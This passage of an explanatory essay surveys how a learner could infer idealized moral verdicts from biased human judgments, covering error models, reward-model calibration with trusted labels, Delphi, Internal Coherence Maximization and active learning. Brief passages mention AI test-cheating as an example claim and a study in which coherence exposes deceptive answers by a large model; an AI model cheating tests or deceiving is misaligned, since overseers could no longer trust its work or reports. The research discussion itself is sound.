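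The evidence is against constant error rates. If each act has one correct verdict, constant rates allow only two levels of condemnation, 1 − *m* for wrong acts and *f* for innocent ones. But the three trolley cases in Awad and colleagues' survey produced three different levels of approval, and the survey had too many participants for chance to explain the differences. Error rates must therefore vary between cases, although they may be similar within a narrow class of cases.

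### A complete error model

If the learner has an error model with every probability specified, it can infer verdicts from judgments, unless people would answer the same way whatever the truth. Irrational behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are worth, while an optimist risks the hole for the larger reward. An observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn from their choice which reward is larger.

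Data can refute a complete model that predicts the wrong pattern of answers. A false model can also predict every answer correctly, as the trolley theories with compensating errors showed. In practice any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for several standard models of how people's choices depend on their values, assuming unlimited data. In the *Boltzmann* model, people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The chance that someone chooses option *a* is proportional to

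e^(*βQ*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the option's value and *β* measures how consistently people choose the better options.

Suppose 60 per cent of people say a doctor should treat Ann first, 30 per cent say Bob and 10 per cent say Carl. A learner that assumes *β* = 1 infers that treating Ann is better than treating Bob by ln(60/30) = 0.69, and treating Bob is better than treating Carl by ln(30/10) = 1.10. If *β* is really 2, the true differences are half as large, but the ranking is the same.

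| The learner's model | How people really choose | Does it find the best option? | Does it rank all the options correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann with a different *β* | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann | Another pattern in which the best option is always the most popular | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | A pattern in which the best option is sometimes less popular than another | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
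| Perfect rationality | Any other pattern | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In the second row, the learner can identify the best option without knowing how people err, as long as that option is the most popular. But a shared bias can make a worse option the most popular. If most people are prejudiced against Ann and so choose to treat someone else first, the Boltzmann model will rate that choice as better.

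Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all such models can lead to the wrong choices if they are wrong about how much people discount the future or what people's actions lead to. Suppose people think that saving 20 lives in thirty years is exactly as good as saving 10 now. A learner that attributes this to impatience may conclude that all lives count equally, while one that assumes people are perfectly patient will conclude that later lives count half as much. The two may then recommend different climate policies. Skalse and Abate expect small mistakes like these to have small effects, but their proofs do not cover this. They also show that limiting the possible values in advance, for example to simple combinations of a few features, usually does not make a model more tolerant of mistakes.

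*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* extends this kind of analysis to people who are still finding out what is good for them. If their choices follow the Boltzmann model with a known *β*, and their estimates of the options' values approach the true values, an observer can eventually recover every option's value, apart from a constant, from how often they choose each one. Assuming only that people perform well on average would let the observer infer only the best option. A moral learner would need to assume that people's opinions are approaching the idealized verdicts. A record of changing opinions can't confirm this, since opinions may also converge on a mistake.

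### Learning the biases

Since a complete error model is hard to write, some researchers would prefer the learner to infer it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for rewards. The agents' biases included being short-sighted, giving in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and underestimating the risk of slipping into a dangerous square. Half of the agents also chose partly at random. A neural network had to infer both the rewards and how the agents turned them into actions.

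Shah and colleagues built the network on the assumption that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which agents do as badly as possible by the opposite rewards, so the researchers separately tried adding two other assumptions. In one version, they assumed that agents are close to optimal and first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. In another, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, which it used to learn how the agents planned.

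The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would get by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve kinds of agent.

| What the network assumed about the agents | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| They plan in the same way in similar environments | 3% |
| They plan in the same way and are close to optimal | 86% |
| They plan in the same way, and some of their rewards are known | 90% |
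| They are perfect planners | 67% |
| They follow the Boltzmann model | 80% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was only an approximate planner. With agents that were perfect planners, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 87 and 88 per cent for the two successful learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, which is true for agents that did not choose at random. Averaged over all twelve kinds of agent, however, the exact algorithm obtained only 72 per cent, because it did very badly with some of the agents that chose at random.

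The experiment was also favourable to the idea because most of the simulated agents were close to optimal and each had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A moral learner would have to assume that people err in similar ways on different moral questions. It would also have to assume either that people are mostly right or that someone knows the right verdict in some cases.

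### How a few trusted judgments correct many flawed ones

A *trusted judgment* is an actual judgment that the learner assumes matches the idealized verdict. Suppose a trusted panel supplies 100 examples of wrong acts and 100 of innocent ones. The public condemns 80 of the wrong acts and 40 of the innocent ones, so its error rates are 20 and 40 per cent. If these rates hold for all the acts, the true share of wrong acts is 50 per cent, as in the last row of the first table. With only 200 trusted judgments, this estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even with unlimited public judgments.

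AI developers have a similar problem when they train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings to score the chatbot's answers. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted ratings to correct a large set of flawed ones. It counts each flawed rating as 1 or 0 and puts it in place of *p* in the earlier formula for the true share, (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

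With the public's error rates from the example, a condemnation counts as (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5 and an approval as (0 − 0.4)/0.4 = −1. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they average to 1 for a wrong act and 0 for an innocent one. If 80 per cent of people condemn a wrong act, its average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. If 40 per cent condemn an innocent act, its average is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.

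Pan and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the two error rates separately for each answer, rather than assuming they are constant. The network adjusts the rates until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. To test this, they took three datasets of rated answers, kept 5 per cent of the training ratings as trusted, and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied between answers. The table shows how well the resulting reward models predicted unaltered ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

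| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate error rates for each answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate rates clearly helped, as expected, because the simulated errors varied between answers. The trusted ratings were the datasets' original ones, and UltraFeedback's came from AI systems.

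A learner can also subtract the average bias without estimating either error rate. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, for cases where an AI system supplies most of the labels and people supply a few. Suppose an AI judge condemns 70 per cent of a large collection of acts. In a random sample that people have also judged, it condemns 72 per cent and they condemn 60 per cent. The learner subtracts the 12-point difference from 70 and estimates that people would condemn 58 per cent of the whole collection. Xia and colleagues subtract bias in the same way from the measure of error that a chatbot's training minimizes.

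In one test, researchers trained a chatbot to summarize forum posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. They reversed 40 per cent of the choices at random and then restored a fifth of the data to the original choices. Without the correction, an AI judge preferred the chatbot's summaries to reference summaries 65 per cent of the time. With the correction, this rose to 79 per cent, close to the 80 per cent for a chatbot trained on all the original choices.

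Random reversals are noise, however, and the method is supposed to remove bias. A more realistic test used a small language model as the flawed judge and a larger one as the trusted judge. The two agreed on only 62 per cent of comparisons. Correction raised the chatbot's success rate from 72 to 79 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for training on the larger model's choices alone. But the larger model also judged the results, so the test measured how well the chatbot had learned to produce answers that the larger model would choose.

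Both methods recover what the trusted judges would say. Suppose half of all acts are wrong, and the trusted panel judges a representative sample of 200 but mistakes 20 of the 100 wrong acts for innocent ones. Calibration then estimates that 40 per cent of all acts are wrong, instead of 50, whether or not the public makes the same mistakes. The panel would also have condemned 40 per cent if it had judged every act.

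### Which moral judgments could a learner trust?

Rawls's considered judgments are an obvious choice of trusted judgments. A learner could compare them with other judgments of the same cases to measure how much haste and self-interest distort people's verdicts. This comparison would not reveal prejudices that survive careful inquiry. Since considered judgments exclude invented cases, they may also be a poor guide to people's errors in surveys.

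Confident verdicts on clear cases, such as that it is wrong to torture a prisoner for amusement, look safer to trust because hardly anyone doubts them. But if researchers use agreement to identify clear cases, they partly determine the error rate they will measure. Suppose they trust the majority wherever at least 95 per cent of people agree. The measured error rate on those cases can't exceed 5 per cent, even if nearly everyone is wrong about some of them.

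People can judge their own errors as well as acts, by reporting their biases. If a juror admits that she favours attractive defendants, the learner can measure the effect of attractiveness on her verdicts and subtract it. Experiments can show that some of these reports are wrong, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments did for philosophers who claimed to have stable opinions about the trolley cases. But people report an influence as a bias only if they think it should not affect their verdicts, so the learner won't correct for favouritism that they regard as loyalty.

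### Does calibration on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

Suppose easy cases make up 80 per cent of the trusted sample but only half of the cases the learner must judge. People condemn too many acts, by 5 percentage points in easy cases and by 30 points in hard ones. The average bias is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points in the trusted sample, but 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5 points in the cases the learner must judge. Subtracting 10 points would therefore leave 7.5 points of bias.

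Xia and colleagues correct for such differences by weighting the trusted judgments. In this example, each easy case would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each hard case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. If only 1 per cent of the trusted cases were hard, each hard case would count 50 times, so a single mistaken verdict could greatly distort the result. If none were hard, no weighting would help. Xia and colleagues therefore assume that trusted labels are available for every relevant kind of case.

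Pan and colleagues need a similar condition for their proof that trusted ratings reveal the true error rates. Every case must have trusted examples of both possible ratings close to it. To calibrate judgments about factory farming, a moral learner would need trusted verdicts that some very similar practices are wrong and others are permissible. People who agreed on those verdicts would already have settled much of the dispute about factory farming.

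Without trusted hard cases, a learner may assume that people are as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones, which can lead it to assign high probability to a wrong verdict. Suppose each person judges 90 per cent of easy cases correctly, but in one hard case a common prejudice leads 70 out of 100 people to approve of a wrong act, while the other 30 condemn it. A learner that applies the 90 per cent figure to this case and treats people's errors as independent multiplies the odds that the act is permissible by 9 for each approval and divides them by 9 for each condemnation. If it starts with even odds, it ends with odds of 9⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁸ to 1, that the act is permissible.

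Calibration is more likely to carry over when the same cause produces the errors in both kinds of case. For example, tiredness may affect a judge's decisions about theft and child custody in similar ways. Researchers could test this by calibrating a learner on the easiest trusted cases and checking its predictions on harder ones, though the hardest questions would remain untested.

We could also use questions that were once disputed and now seem settled. Eighteenth-century judgments about slavery, for example, show how people can err when a practice is profitable and familiar. To learn from these judgments, we have to trust our own verdict on slavery, which seems safe. We also have to make the much less certain assumption that today's errors resemble those of the past.

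### Acting without a single answer

A learner may have to act while several answers are still possible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that some research on inferring rewards tries to identify the entire set of plausible rewards. The learner can then look for an option that is acceptable under every reward in that set.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a medical experiment on octopuses, and the data show only that the idealized moral weight of their suffering, *w*, is between 0 and 1. The value of each option is its medical benefit minus *w* times the suffering it causes.

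| Option | Benefit | Suffering | Value if *w* = 0 | Value if *w* = 0.2 | Value if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 | −10 |
| Smaller experiment with anaesthetic | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| No experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment is acceptable here if it is at least as good as doing nothing. The smaller experiment is acceptable for every possible weight, but the full one is not if *w* is more than 0.5. Choosing the smaller experiment gives up 4 units of value if octopus suffering has no weight. If the learner's best guess is that *w* is 0.2, this choice gives up 1 unit on average to avoid a possible loss of 10.

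If better data showed that *w* was at most 0.4, the full experiment would also be acceptable. But if weights of up to 2 were possible, the smaller experiment could have a value of 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, and doing nothing would be the only option acceptable for every weight. A learner that only chooses options acceptable for every weight it can't rule out will therefore tend to do nothing.

Doing nothing may be wrong, for instance if patients have a strong claim to the treatment the experiment might produce. If no option is acceptable for every weight, the learner can choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With *w* between 0 and 1, the largest possible regret is 4 for the smaller experiment, 10 for no experiment and 11 for the full one.

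These rules protect the learner only if the range contains the true value. Suppose the learner caps *w* at 0.4 because almost nobody gives octopuses a higher weight. If people share a bias against animals, the true weight may be 0.9, and the full experiment that the learner considered acceptable would have a value of −8.

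## What have AI systems trained without trusted moral labels recovered?

Developers of AI systems that give moral verdicts have mostly trained them without trusted judgments. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that answered questions about everyday right and wrong. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Delphi answered "It's wrong" to "killing a bear" and "It's okay" to "killing a bear to save your child".

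*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that such training can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they supplied the judgments. Much of the material came from Reddit, and the annotators whose backgrounds were reported were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgments were not about morality. For example, Delphi classified it as bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Delphi therefore predicted people's actual judgments, and it had no model of the errors in those judgments that could have been used to infer idealized verdicts.

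### Labels that predict one another

A newer approach needs no human labels. It starts from a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as a chatbot. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that a base model has already learned concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness from its reading, and only needs a way to apply them. Their algorithm, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another. It gives each set of labels the score

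*U* = *α* Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*,

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label, P is the probability that the base model gives to that label, *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The next table uses invented probabilities and *α* = 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with.

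| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability | Contradictions, *I* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71 | 0 | −71 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

Calling every claim true scores best here, although it produces two contradictions, each of which the formula counts twice. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty did leave many contradictions in practice, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

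1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the base model considers most likely, given the examples labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
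5. Return to step 2.

The second row of the table reverses the labels in the first and is just as consistent. The base model assigns it a lower probability because of the text about lying and cheating in its training data. That text therefore selects between the two labelings, as the assumption that most judges are right usually does in Dawid and Skene's method.

The algorithm did well on questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on its own ICM labels was 91 per cent accurate, compared with 92 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The method identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a version of the chatbot Claude 4 Sonnet. Another AI system rated this version as highly, on average, as one trained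 on human labels, but lower on mathematics and coding.

These results are the best reason to hope that the method could also improve on people's moral judgments. It can evidently outperform human judges and reject mistakes that many people make. However, common misconceptions have well-known corrections that a model can learn from its training text, but it could not learn from that text how to correct a prejudice that nearly every writer shared.

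The method also fails if the base model does not already associate the right concept with the task. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs that always labeled the poem mentioning the sun as the better one. The algorithm did no better than chance because the model did not associate mentions of the sun with a poem's quality.

### Moral labels from four base models

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using three tests and four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B).

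| Test | Cases | Example | Source of the "right" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank | 2,024 | "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" | Crowdworkers |
| ETHICS | 1,024 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice and utilitarianism | "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" | Crowdworkers and Reddit users, filtered for agreement |
| Human rights | 8,094, combining 38 rights with 213 groups of people | "Women have the right to equal pay" | The principle that every group has the same rights |

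On Norm Bank, the labels from each of the four models agreed with people's answers at least 81 per cent of the time. The models did better than their chatbot versions and at least as well as models trained on human labels. On ETHICS, ICM did much better than simply asking the base model, but the gains varied between kinds of case.

| Model | Commonsense cases, before and after ICM | Utilitarian cases, before and after ICM |
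|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The choice of questions may also lower the scores. In one, a speaker spends the afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, and the model must decide whether it is more pleasant that the boy giggled or that he got tired enough to nap. A moral concept may not help to answer this, since it is hardly a moral question.

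They also trained a reward model on Norm Bank without human labels. ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples. A first model learned from these and labelled the rest, and the final model learned from the whole set. Its judgments matched people's on 71 to 75 per cent of new cases, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning. Their results support the narrower conclusion that base models contain enough information to predict many of the moral judgments people agree on.

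### Why a perfect learner might score lower

Suppose the answers to a moral test come from common opinion and match the idealized verdicts in 90 per cent of cases. A learner that found every idealized verdict would score 90 per cent, and one that reproduced common opinion would score 100, so the test would rank the wrong learner first. If a shared bias affected only 2 per cent of the Norm Bank sample, or about 40 cases, the learner that found every idealized verdict would still score 2 points below the one that reproduced common opinion.

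Filtering for agreement removes noise but keeps shared bias. ETHICS discarded ambiguous cases, for example by requiring four of five annotators to agree. Five randomly chosen annotators will meet this requirement 38 per cent of the time if people are evenly divided about an act, but 98 per cent of the time if 95 per cent of people make the same mistake about it. The filter therefore favours the cases in which a shared mistake is hardest to notice.

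The base models also learned from text by people much like the annotators. As with the judges who all followed a common opinion, the models and the annotators could agree because they are right or because they share a bias. The models' training text may even have included the tests, since ETHICS and Norm Bank have been public since 2021. Wen and colleagues could not rule out such contamination in their own experiments because they had no access to Llama's training text.

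### Human rights as an answer key

The human-rights test counts a model as mistaken whenever it fails to affirm a right for one of the groups, which include poor people, Muslims and people from North Korea, so the test does not depend on a poll. The average error rate across the four models was 11.97 per cent for base models, 9.85 per cent for chatbots and 4.1 per cent for ICM. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

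Here the researchers make the normative assumption that all these groups have the same rights, which most readers will accept. Given that assumption, the test can detect a bias even if most people share it, which Norm Bank and ETHICS cannot do. But it covers only biases that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already condemns. The test's 213 groups include no animals, so a learner that gave no weight to animals could get a perfect score.

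Some of the errors may not be moral errors. The test includes statements about how the world is, such as that members of a group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", which it treats as the reverse of a right. A model that affirms this statement about people from North Korea apparently fails, although its answer may be factually correct. All the models made fewer errors on statements about what rights people *should* have.

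ICM may also have an advantage that has little to do with morality. It rewards labels that predict one another, and the test repeats each sentence 213 times, changing only the group. If the algorithm labels the sentence true for most groups, this reward favors labeling it true for the rest. That helps remove arbitrary differences between groups, but it would be just as effective at making a learner deny rights to every species of farm animal.

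### When the most obvious feature is the wrong one

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in which unsupervised methods fail. One of the methods they tested needs less compute than ICM and has a model repeatedly relabel examples based on its previous labels. They did not test ICM itself, but they report that this method had earlier produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

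One experiment used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, almost every method, including the one that needs fewer resources, still sorted them mainly by political leaning. In a similar experiment with comments from a news site, the methods were supposed to detect sexual explicitness, but most detected toxicity at least as well. The method that needs fewer resources avoided this mistake.

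For moral judgments, common opinion is probably a more obvious feature than the idealized verdict, because so much text expresses what people approve of. Telling a model to label acts by what informed and impartial people would say might therefore have little effect on its labels.

Canavan and colleagues also combined solutions to mathematical problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims intermediate scores. Every method that worked without labels for these questions was roughly as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. A moral learner with this fault would not decline to answer disputed questions. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people will mostly use these methods where they have no correct answers to check them against.

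Some evidence suggests that coherence can expose falsehoods. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a very small model could distinguish honest from deceptive answers by the much larger GPT-5 when it measured how well the answers fitted together. The deceptive answers fooled the same small model when it judged them directly. Lies may be easier to detect this way than prejudices, because a liar has to make an invented claim consistent with everything else, while a society can adjust its other beliefs to suit a prejudice over centuries.

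### A test that could tell them apart

To distinguish idealized verdicts from shared bias, a test needs cases where they differ. It also needs answers that do not come from the opinions in the model's training text.

Researchers could, for example, train a base model only on text from before 1800, use ICM to label claims about slavery and the rights of women, and compare the labels with today's verdicts, which would serve as trusted judgments. If the labels marked slavery as wrong more consistently than writers of the period did, this would be evidence that coherence can correct a shared bias. The test should also include changes that now look like mistakes, because otherwise a method that always matched reformers' views would pass. For instance, a model trained on text from before 1930 could label claims about eugenics, which many reformers of the time supported.

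A second test could use the experiments on information described earlier. Suppose two groups judge 1,000 practices, one of them after studying the facts, and the majorities differ on 50. Only those 50 can show whether a model's labels follow informed or uninformed opinion. A model that agreed with the uninformed group on all 1,000 would still agree with the informed group on 95 per cent. This test would check for errors caused by ignorance but not by partiality. The results would have to be new, so that the model could not have been trained on them.

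### The same verdict for different reasons

Because people's verdicts are an ambiguous standard, some researchers also compare the reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 cases from ETHICS. For three of the five kinds of case, the annotators also chose reasons from a list. The researchers put the same questions to several AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three systems gave the same verdict as the majority of annotators in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. Unlike the base models in the ICM experiments, they had been given extensive further training.

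The reasons matched much less closely. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of moral principles by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on at least one. If one person cites harm and disrespect and another cites harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third.

| Kind of case | Between annotators | Between the three leading models | Between annotators and models |
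|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Deontology | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The annotators agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with the models, so the low figures in the last column are weaker evidence of a difference between them than the pattern of answers. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the deontology cases, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38 per cent, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

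Such differences matter if they lead to different verdicts elsewhere. In one example, someone asked about walking the dog replies that he walked the dog yesterday. The annotators again rejected the excuse as irrelevant, but one of the smaller models accepted it. A learner that looks for wrongdoing could easily miss a bad excuse that involves no wrongdoing. However, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. Even perfect agreement on reasons would not rule out shared bias, because people can share bad reasons as well as bad verdicts.

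*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) found that models' apparent moral skill depends on how researchers present the cases. Members of the public compared answers by six chatbots with answers by non-philosophers. On 12 published cases, every model did at least as well as the non-philosophers. On 12 new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details, three models were significantly worse at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning a comparison fell from 53 to 41 per cent. The new cases were both unpublished and less tidy, so the experiment does not show whether the models had relied on memory of the published cases or on their tidiness. Either explanation would make scores on ETHICS and Norm Bank poor guides to performance on real problems.

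### Learning from people whose answers change

A learner can question people directly instead of relying on old text. To save time, it may use *active learning*, choosing each new question as the one that should be most informative given the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, warn that active learning relies on assumptions that moral judgments often violate. In one study, people chose between kidney patients in ten daily sessions, with some questions repeated across sessions. On certain repeated questions, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

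Keswani and colleagues simulated people who chose between patients by adding up weighted features, such as age and time on the waiting list. They compared active learning with asking random questions under three kinds of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person's rule changes | After 20 questions, she considers only the most important feature | One active method usually recovered with 5 features, but with 10 it could do no better than random questions, or worse |
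| The learner assumes the wrong kind of rule | She gives dependants more weight if the patient is young, but the learner assumes a fixed weight | The advantage of active learning shrank or disappeared as the mismatch grew |
| Answers are noisy | She chooses inconsistently between patients who seem almost equally deserving | One active method still did better than random questions |

Active learning performs worse when the person's rule changes because its early questions targeted a rule the person no longer follows. When the learner assumes the wrong kind of rule, further questions can only help it find the best rule of that kind. In the example with dependants, a fixed weight will be too low for young patients or too high for old ones, however many questions she answers. The noise in the third row is easier to handle because it leaves the underlying rule unchanged. When the weights themselves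 varied from question to question, active learning helped only if the variation was small.

The simulations score the learner on how well it predicts the person's choices, so after her rule changes, the new rule counts as correct. That is reasonable if she has thought harder about the patients and now takes more into account. But Keswani and colleagues also simulate people who switch to deciding by a single feature to save effort. A learner that adapts quickly then scores well for learning a shortcut, although the person's earlier answers may have been closer to her idealized verdicts.
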